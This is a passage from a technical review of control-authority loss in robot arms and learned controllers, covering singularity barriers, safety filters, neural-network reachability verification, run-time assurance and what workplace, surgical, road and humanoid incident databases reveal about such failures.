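where *m* is manipulability, m₀ its floor and *a* a constant. The closer the arm is to a singular configuration, the less kinetic energy it may have. This makes the braking requirement easy to check. At the edge of the safe region, a braking torque of *a* times the slope of manipulability is always enough, however fast the arm is moving. For the two-link arm, with Woolfrey's *a* of 25 joules, that is at most 25 N·m at the elbow, on top of the torque that holds the arm up. The price is that an arm at the floor must stand completely still, even if the motion it wants is sideways and harmless.

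In Woolfrey's simulation, a seven-joint KUKA iiwa pressed its hand against a wall with 10 N of force while following a path along the surface. Woolfrey used the arm's spare motion to push it towards singular configurations and joint limits. The constrained controller stayed within the joint limits, kept manipulability at a reasonable level and, after an initial disturbance, held the contact force. The hand's orientation became inaccurate only at the end, when joint 7 reached its limit. A classical controller ran into three joint limits and lost contact with the wall several times. Since joint limits caused those failures, the comparison shows little about the singularity barrier.

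| Filter | What the proof covers | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Forghani and colleagues | All eigenvalues stay above a floor, with unlimited inputs | Two-link arm and needle, both simulated |
| Operational-space barriers | The standard barrier theorem, without motor limits | Simulated and real Panda |
| Gessow and colleagues | The arm stays safe, and the filter blocks no harmless command at the edge, with unlimited inputs | Two-link arm, simulated |
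| Woolfrey | Correct contact forces, but not that the constraints always have a solution | KUKA iiwa, simulated |

### What happens to a policy whose commands change

In the tests of these four filters, every command came from a person, a fixed path or a hand-written controller. Unlike these, a learned policy may react badly when a filter corrects its commands.

Filters that run after learned policies mostly guard against other dangers. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters for vision-language-action models that prevent collisions or enforce rules based on what an object is, such as how to handle a fragile one. Agarwal's filter is also meant to prevent collisions. It encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm of a simulated Panda arm in five ellipsoids and acts to keep them away from a moving object while π0.5 does household tasks. The benchmark counts a collision whenever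 the object moves by more than 1 mm, and the filter cut collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter, compared with 11 of 16 without it.

The barrier theorem would rule out collisions if its premises held, but most of them fail in practice, so Agarwal presents the reduction as an experimental result, not a guarantee. Errors in locating the hazard, typically about 5 cm while it moves, are a large part of the problem. But even with exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion, 18.4% of runs in one test condition ended in a collision.

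The filter's predictions of how the forearm will move can also be very wrong near singular configurations, such as when the arm is almost straight. The filter converts the hand command to joint speeds with a plain pseudoinverse, which in these configurations can give speeds that the robot's real controller would never produce. A collision filter may therefore need a singularity barrier to keep its own predictions accurate.

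Task success barely changed in simulated runs with moving hazards, at 62.9% without Agarwal's filter and 61.4% with it. Success also barely changed in tests with stationary hazards, but the runs failed differently. Unfinished runs that avoided the object rose from 1.5% to 21.9% of all runs, while those that disturbed it fell from about 38.5% to 16.4%. The filter altered about a quarter of all commands, but the controller, π0.5, plans ten actions at a time and cannot adjust to a correction until its next plan.

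*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a related problem with a physical robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The arm ran a policy learned from demonstrations. From one of three starting conditions, the safety filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations unlike those in the demonstrations, and the policy succeeded less often.

A singularity barrier could have the same effect, and the effect could be particularly persistent. Once the filter stops the hand short of full stretch, the policy may keep repeating its outward command, as it may when MoveIt Servo halts an arm, leaving the arm safe but unable to finish its task. The policy that Guptasarma and colleagues trained to fetch a cup at the edge of the workspace would fail every time if the barrier stopped the hand before it reached the cup. Recording the demonstrations with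 the filter on would at least give the policy examples of a stopped hand and of what the operator did next.

### Verifying the network itself

Engineers use reachability analysis to try to show that the network never gives a bad command, whereas a filter can only correct one. The analysis starts from a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could output in them, bounds the states those commands could lead to, and repeats from there. If none of the resulting sets touches a forbidden region, the machine is safe for the period the analysis covers.

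The difficulty is that the bounds grow. Take a network with a single neuron that straightens the elbow until it reaches 0.3 rad:

elbow speed = −2 max(0, q − 0.3)

Suppose the elbow starts somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0 rad, where its speed can range from −1.4 to −0.4 rad/s, and the controller updates every 0.1 s. Adding the extremes at each step gives a range of 0.36 to 0.96 rad after one step and 0.23 to 0.95 rad after two. The second range wrongly implies that the elbow might pass 0.3 rad, which it never does. The true range after two steps is 0.43 to 0.75 rad. The calculated range is too wide because the calculation pairs the smallest angle with the speed that belongs to the largest.

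Tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV reduce this error by tracking how each output depends on the inputs. Developers compare them every year on a shared set of problems. The established problems have up to about a dozen state variables and networks of tens to hundreds of neurons, and the proofs usually cover a few seconds of motion from a small set of starting states. The network in the racing drone that beat three human champions has 192 neurons in three layers, so its size alone would not rule out a proof. A vision-language-action model has billions of parameters and takes camera images as input, and nobody has a precise mathematical description of every image a camera might capture in a kitchen.

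Verification also takes more computation when the arm has more state variables. A two-link arm has four (two angles and two speeds), and a seven-joint arm has fourteen. Dividing the range of each variable into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for the first arm and 100 trillion for the second. Good tools avoid a complete grid but often still have to split the starting set.

One standard problem for these tools, a double pendulum with a motor at each joint, does include a singular configuration. The pendulum is mechanically a two-link arm, and some of its usual starting states put both links in one line. However, the network commands joint torques, and the property to prove is a bound on joint angles and speeds. No part of the system inverts the Jacobian, so the straight posture needs no special treatment, but the proof does not cover the hand.

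For a policy that outputs hand velocities, whether the analysis works depends on the inverse-kinematics layer. If the range of possible elbow angles includes zero, an exact inverse puts no upper bound on joint speed, and the analysis gives no useful result. Damping of 0.1 limits joint speed to 0.5 rad/s for hand commands of up to 0.1 m/s, so the bounds stay finite. No published proof appears to cover a learned policy on a six- or seven-joint arm as it passes through a singular configuration.

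### Handing over to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance, a method used in aviation, is cruder but scales better. A complicated controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the present state. If the simple controller would soon be unable to recover, it takes over. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

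The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter works in this way, with a human pilot in the place of the complicated controller. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where it could no longer miss the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at about 5 g. At constant speed *v*, a pull-up of *n* g from a dive at angle γ loses a height of

(v²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

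An aircraft flying at 250 m/s and pulling 5 g loses 210 m of height when recovering from a 30-degree dive and 750 m from a 60-degree dive. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system can therefore wait until quite late to take over. This matters because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying.

The calculation assumes that the wings can produce enough lift for 5 g. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying slower than 2.2 times its level stalling speed will stall before it reaches 5 g. A trusted controller needs control authority like any other controller, so the monitor has to account for how much is left.

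For a robot arm, the natural trusted controller is one that brakes every joint. It needs no inverse kinematics and works equally well in a singular configuration, because every joint can still turn there. An elbow moving at 3 rad/s and braking at 10 rad/s² turns 26 degrees before it stops. A monitor that runs ten times a second, as many policies do, can add as much as 17 degrees, while one that runs 1,000 times a second adds less than a fifth of a degree. Stopping is usually safe for an arm bolted to a bench. A humanoid in mid-stride or a drone in a turn cannot just stop, so its trusted controller has to balance or hover, possibly with motors that are already saturated.

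## Injury records and incident reports

Engineers design proofs and filters around failures they have already imagined. Accident records could show which failures happen in practice, but the people who compile them mainly need to know who was hurt, how badly and at what cost. Few records include the joint angles or good description of posture a reader would need to recognise that an arm was in a singular configuration, or the software details needed to recognise a learned controller.

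### What the databases cover

In the United States, employers must notify OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, when a worker loses a limb or an eye or is hospitalized because of an accident at work. Sanders, Şener and Chen (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, 2024) searched these notifications for accidents involving robots. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, 2026) examined a much larger set of injuries, most of them minor.

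For surgical robots, the main source is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public database of problems with medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed its early reports. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covered the most recent decade of reports on da Vinci, the most widely used system. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active shortly before impact.

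| Records | Period | Cases | Main findings | Closest the coding comes to lost control authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries at US workplaces | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | Finger amputations and fractures | Free text only |
| Ohio injury claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Contact with objects and equipment, 57.9% | Whether the robot had power |
| FDA reports, surgical robots | 2000–2013 | 10,624 reports | Pieces of instruments falling into the patient, 14.7% | Unintended operation of instruments, 8.6% |
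| FDA reports, da Vinci systems | January 2015–June 2025 | 66,651 reports | 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 operations | Type of malfunction |
| US car crashes, NHTSA's first release | July 2021–May 2022 | 392 with driver assistance, 130 with automated driving | No cause assigned | Speed and road surface |

None of these records has a code for a singular configuration or for a learned controller.

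### Robots at work

The Ohio study is the most careful attempt to learn about the robots themselves. Suresh and colleagues started with 2,399 claims that matched keywords such as "cobot", "servo motor" and "teach pendant". Three reviewers read each claim and found that 1,076 involved a robot. Reviewers then noted whether the robot was fixed or mobile, collaborative or autonomous, caged or uncaged, and powered or unpowered.

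Each claim describes the accident in one to three sentences, so the reviewers often lacked basic details. In 55% of claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power.

Many of the claims have nothing to do with control, including 202 in which the robot was unpowered. Overexertion accounts for another fifth of all claims, including those of workers who strained their backs while lifting robot parts. The claims most likely to include an uncontrolled movement are the 301 in which an object or piece of equipment struck the worker and the 144 in which one caught or squeezed the worker. Together they make up 41% of the total. It is unknown how many of them involved an arm near a singular configuration.

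The category "autonomous or automatic" can't be used to find claims involving learned controllers. It contains only 34 claims, and the paper's example is an automated guided vehicle that ran over a worker's hand. Such vehicles can follow fixed routes without any learning. The claims also end in 2020, before anyone had built a vision-language-action model.

The severe injury reports have similar limits. Sanders and colleagues searched the written accounts for what the worker was doing and what set off the accident, and concluded that the accounts need more structure and detail. Stationary robots caused 54 of the 77 accidents they found, leading to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, leading to 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet.

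Records of deaths are no easier to interpret. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified cases through a keyword search of the national census of fatal injuries. According to Suresh and colleagues, that census contains 41 robot-related deaths over those 26 years, and robots struck or crushed most of the victims. Keyword searches also return odd results, such as the entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes" under "Robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*.

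*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The study traces root causes using information such as the type of accident, the injured body part and the work procedure, none of which gives the robot arm's posture.

Unexpected movement is the category most suggestive of lost control authority. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 human–robot incidents in which "unexpected activation" accounted for over 60%. That term could include an arm that suddenly spun its wrist, but it could also include a robot that started when a worker thought it was off, which involves no loss of control authority.

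OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors, shows how hard it can be to tell from an accident description whether a robot lost control authority. It cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people work within the arm's reach. In one of its examples, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker. The manual lists possible causes, such as a worker who did not know the program, poor visibility and a control unit with no enabling device. A wrist that flipped near a singular configuration would also fit the description, though nothing in the example suggests that this happened.

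### Surgical robots

A surgical robot turns a surgeon's hand movements into movements of small instruments inside the patient. Because the surgeon is in command, incident reports on these robots are of little use for studying learned policies. They are more useful for studying singular configurations, since the arms have to follow hand motions that nobody planned in advance.

Alemzadeh and colleagues built software to extract information from the written part of each report, and checked its output by hand. The 10,624 reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In about 7% of all cases the surgeons switched to a technique without the robot, and in about 3% they restarted the system. Besides broken pieces, common malfunctions included electrical arcing (10.5%), unintended operation of instruments (8.6%, or about 910 reports) and system errors (5%, or about 530). A singular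 configuration could lead to unintended operation or a system error. The researchers warn that readers often cannot identify all the causes from the reports.

Manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of these reports. Some of them wrongly categorized events that involved an injury to the patient, filing 160 as "malfunction" or "other".

It is also unclear how many malfunctions go unreported. The reports amount to fewer than 0.6 per 100 operations, which Alemzadeh and colleagues treat as a lower bound. In the individual hospital studies they collected, malfunctions affected an average of 3% of operations, which suggests that the database misses most of them. But Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled published results and found rates of 0.1% for the device and 0.4% for its instruments. Newer robots, different definitions of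 a malfunction and different ways of averaging could all help explain why these rates are lower than the 3% average.

Hsieh and Huang compared da Vinci models and found about 30 times as many injury reports per operation for the SP as for the X and Xi. All the SP's instruments enter through a single opening and bend inside the body, but the comparison does not show that this geometry caused the higher rate. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations, and hospitals may report problems with a newer machine more readily.

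Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 adverse events in 521 FDA reports from 2017 to 2021 on robots that help surgeons replace hips. Hardware failure during the operation accounted for 304 of them. That category may include anything from a broken pin to a motor fault.

### Cars on public roads

NHTSA's crash reports are more useful for identifying crashes that involved automated systems, because a crash qualifies only if such a system was active. The regulator's first release, in June 2022, listed 130 crashes with automated driving and 392 with driver assistance. These counts were not adjusted for distance driven, so they cannot show which type of system was safer.

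The form asks for the car's speed, the road surface and the software version. It records whether the road was wet, but not how much grip the tyres had left. Companies may withhold the software version as confidential, and even when disclosed, it does not show whether a neural network chose the steering angle or only recognised objects in the camera image. Many cars use learning to recognise objects and a conventional controller to choose the steering angle.

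To find out whether a car lost control authority, an investigator would need the commanded and actual steering angle, the wheel speeds and the car's sideways acceleration. Cars measure all of these, but the public form does not include them. Investigations of individual incidents sometimes give much more detail than the databases, so they are a better source on mechanisms.

### Humanoids without ground contact

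The clearest accident with a learned controller involved a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 m tall and weighing 47 kg. In July 2025 it was hanging from a small crane during a test when it began to thrash. Dynamic Business describes a video in which the robot knocks over equipment and sends boxes across the room before the crane comes down. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), adds that the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians.

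The operator was Cix Liv, whose team develops fighting robots that people control through virtual-reality headsets. According to VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, Liv soon blamed human error, writing that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground".

This explanation makes mechanical sense. Suppose a balance controller for a robot of this mass applies 23 N·m at the ankle. On the floor, that torque moves the point of support by 5 cm, which is a useful correction. When the robot hangs from the crane, the same torque accelerates only the foot. If the foot and the moving parts of its motor have a moment of inertia of 0.05 kg·m², the foot accelerates at 460 rad/s² and reaches 4.6 rad/s within 10 milliseconds. The body keeps swinging, so the controller keeps detecting an error and trying to correct it.

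The robot had therefore lost the ability to move its body by pushing on the ground. A hanging robot may well have nearly straight knees, but nobody documented a singular configuration, and the thrashing can be explained without one. The word "policy" strongly suggests a learned controller, though the quoted explanation does not describe its training. The explanation of the cause comes from the operator, with no published joint logs or independent investigation to confirm it.

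A simple check could have prevented the accident. The robot weighs about 460 N, so software could block the policy from starting until the feet carry, for example, half of that weight.

An earlier H1 case is much harder to interpret. A video that spread in May 2025 shows a robot of this type flailing near two people in a factory. The accounts do not even agree on what happened:

- TechSpot describes a robot that flails its arms while it walks forward, and calls the cause unclear.
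- Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, describes a robot that hangs from a crane. One of the people regains control by adjusting its support.
- OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that only a complete power shutdown stopped it. The entry blames badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance the robot, without naming anyone who examined them.

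A balance controller running in a hanging robot would also fit this case. The resemblance to the July accident is a reason to ask for the logs, but it isn't evidence of the cause. It is also uncertain whether the controller was learned.

Larger collections of humanoid accidents group them by what happened to the person. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events into 12 types. The most common are falls onto a person, with 18 events, and strikes from an arm or torso, with 15. Only seven events are classed as control or power faults. Falls caused by a saturated ankle motor, a slip or a step the camera missed would all go into the same category.

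### Steering locked by an invalid number

In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace series pulled away from the start, turned sharply right and hit a wall. A member of its team said online that something had gone wrong during an earlier lap to prepare the car's systems, and the steering command had become "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. The steering then locked fully to the right. According to the same account, the logs showed that the planned path was good and the controller was trying to steer left, but the steering no longer responded.

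A NaN is dangerous because ordinary limits may not catch it and can turn it into an extreme command. Suppose software restricts a steering command to the range from −1 to 1 by taking the larger of the command and −1, and then the smaller of the result and 1. In the C programming language, the standard functions for this ignore a NaN and return the other number. The first step therefore returns −1, the second leaves it unchanged, and the undefined command becomes full steering lock to one side. Whether this happened in the Roborace car is speculation.

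The car lost its steering authority while its tyres still had grip. Nobody reported a kinematic singularity, and nothing in the team's explanation suggests that the controller was learned. A singularity in a formula, such as the one for tyre slip at standstill, could in principle have produced the NaN, but the team did not mention such a calculation.

Learned controllers can also output NaN near singular configurations, as the plain networks that Yang and colleagues tested on near-singular arm paths did. An exact inverse can do the same when the arm is perfectly straight. Any layer above the motors should therefore check that each command is a finite number before applying a limit, and brake if any is not.

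### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. On November 15, 1967, one broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. The plane had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, meaning how far the control surfaces moved in response to a given error.

It needed to do so because the surfaces' authority changed enormously during a flight. The turning moment from a control surface is proportional to air density and to the square of speed. The air at 20 km is about 1,000 times as dense as at 70 km. At the same speed, a given movement of a surface therefore turns the aircraft about 1,000 times as strongly at 20 km. A gain that is barely sufficient at the higher altitude will make the aircraft oscillate violently at the lower one. (Near the top of its flight, the X-15 relied on small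 rocket thrusters instead.)

The MH-96 raised the gain, without a model of the air, until a small, rapid oscillation showed that the control surfaces were having a strong effect, and then lowered the gain.

During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the control system. The aircraft drifted off its heading, began to descend at the wrong angle and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but then the adaptive system began to oscillate in pitch. The control surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and the oscillation kept the system from lowering its gain as the air thickened. The forces on the aircraft grew until they tore it apart.

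An accident board formally investigated this accident, unlike the humanoid and race-car accidents. It attributed the initial loss of control to several factors, including distraction from the electrical problem and a probable misreading of an instrument. The adaptive controller did not cause the first deviation, but it helped destroy an aircraft that had already recovered from a spin.

The aircraft lost control authority first through thin air and then through saturation, with no kinematic singularity on record. Its controller, the MH-96, was adaptive but not learned in the modern sense, since engineers had written the rule that changed its gain. The case is still relevant to learned control because the MH-96 estimated the available authority from the aircraft's response, and saturation made that estimate unreliable when it was needed. A policy that estimates grip or thrust from recent motion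 could be vulnerable in the same way.

### Failed joints and jerking arms

On May 27, 2026, Canadarm2, the large robot arm on the International Space Station, reported a problem in one of its joints. In *Joint issue on Canadarm2* (2026), the Canadian Space Agency said the station's partners had paused non-urgent work and agreed to replace the joint during a spacewalk. The cause was still under study in June.

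With one of its seven joints out of action, the arm has less range but may still be able to move in every direction. The fault was in a joint rather than in the arm's geometry, and the agency's account involves no learned controller. The case is still a good example of how an operator can report a failure, because the agency gives the date and the failed part without guessing at a cause.

In recalls of surgical robots, symptoms alone can suggest the wrong cause. A 2019 FDA notice concerns da Vinci X arms that resisted, hesitated and jerked. The manufacturer traced the problem to points of high friction in the arms, and the FDA listed the cause as process control. An engineer who read only the description of the symptoms might suspect a singular configuration instead. In a separate notice, the FDA warns that broken screws in an instrument mount could cause unintended movement of the instrument's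 tip.

The Robot Report describes a fault in the Senhance surgical robot in which the part that moves an instrument kept rotating in one direction after the surgeon had disengaged remote control. The surgeon could no longer stop it by the normal means, but the emergency stop still worked. The manufacturer reported no harm to patients, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

Of these cases, a recall of the da Vinci SP comes closest to having a geometric cause. According to Consumer Recalls USA's *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls da Vinci SP surgical system*, the instrument tips and camera could vibrate if the user kept pushing against the force feedback in the hand control while in a particular adjustment mode and with the arm near its vertical position limit. Intuitive Surgical blamed a software anomaly and called these conditions extremely rare.

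The fault therefore depended on the arm's position, as a singularity does, although a position limit is an end stop, not a singularity. The recall mentions neither a singular configuration nor a learned controller. It shows that engineers can precisely describe a position-dependent fault when they have the machine's data.

### Accidents with no sign of lost authority

Some widely shared incidents probably involved no loss of control authority. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked an engineer during a motion test and stayed on its feet, which requires ample control authority. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes the G1 as capable of imitating motion in real time. If the robot was copying a person's kick, it executed its command correctly, and the failure was that someone stood too close.

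In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and the fumes sent 24 workers to hospital. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and company disclosures, classifies the risk as a "lack of robustness". But its entry leaves out who made the machine and why it hit the can. The machine could have missed its target, or a worker could have put the can in the wrong place. The label is a judgment about the type of risk, so it should not count as evidence of a control failure.

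### What under-reporting could hide

None of these cases involves both a learned controller and a documented kinematic singularity. The H1 robot in the July 2025 accident was probably running a learned policy, but it lost contact with the ground. The fault behind the SP recall depended on posture, but it occurred at an end stop while a surgeon was in control. A singular configuration has not been established as the cause of any of the arm accidents, with or without learning.

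Such accidents may really be rare. Most factory arms repeat tested programs, and many controllers stop or slow the arm near a singular configuration, as safety standards have long required in manual mode. Learned policies mostly run in laboratories, at low speed and with few people nearby.

Injury and incident records would look much the same even if loss of control authority were fairly common. When an arm stops with a fault, nobody is hurt or files a claim. The operator may not know why it stopped. According to Hayes and colleagues, even operators who had taken the manufacturers' courses needed a long time to understand such stops. An operator who is hurt in a similar event is likely to report only that the robot moved unexpectedly.

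Failures of research robots leave even fewer records. When a policy fails at a singular configuration in a laboratory, a paper may mention it only in passing, as happened with one vision-language-action policy. The failure would not appear in an injury database unless it hurt someone.

Injury records are also incomplete. Suresh and colleagues point out that the Ohio system excludes many temporary workers and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Other workers do not file claims because they fear retaliation or lost working time. Company reports to investors do not supply the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* found no mention of AI harm in Amazon's annual filings before or after the bear-repellent accident.

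Better classification of robot injuries would help a little. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health complained of a "lack of standard classification codes for robot-related injuries" (Claims Journal, 2019). The CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* describes how investigators in Washington State have had to search injury data and inspectors' reports for keywords. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. An investigator could use it to find the arm's geometry and therefore its possible singular configurations, but not its posture when the injury happened.

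An investigator could use the joint angles recorded at the moment of an accident to calculate the smallest singular value of the arm's Jacobian, which shows how close the arm was to a singularity. Ten seconds of readings from a seven-joint arm, at 1,000 readings a second per joint and 4 bytes each, take up only 280 kilobytes. If the commands and the software version were stored too, the investigator could also check whether a motor had saturated and whether a learned policy was running.

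If investigators had joint-angle logs from 300 representative robot-arm accidents and found no singular configuration in any of them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such accidents involve one. The existing databases contain far more than 300 accidents, but they do not record joint angles, so investigators cannot use them to set a limit on the rate.
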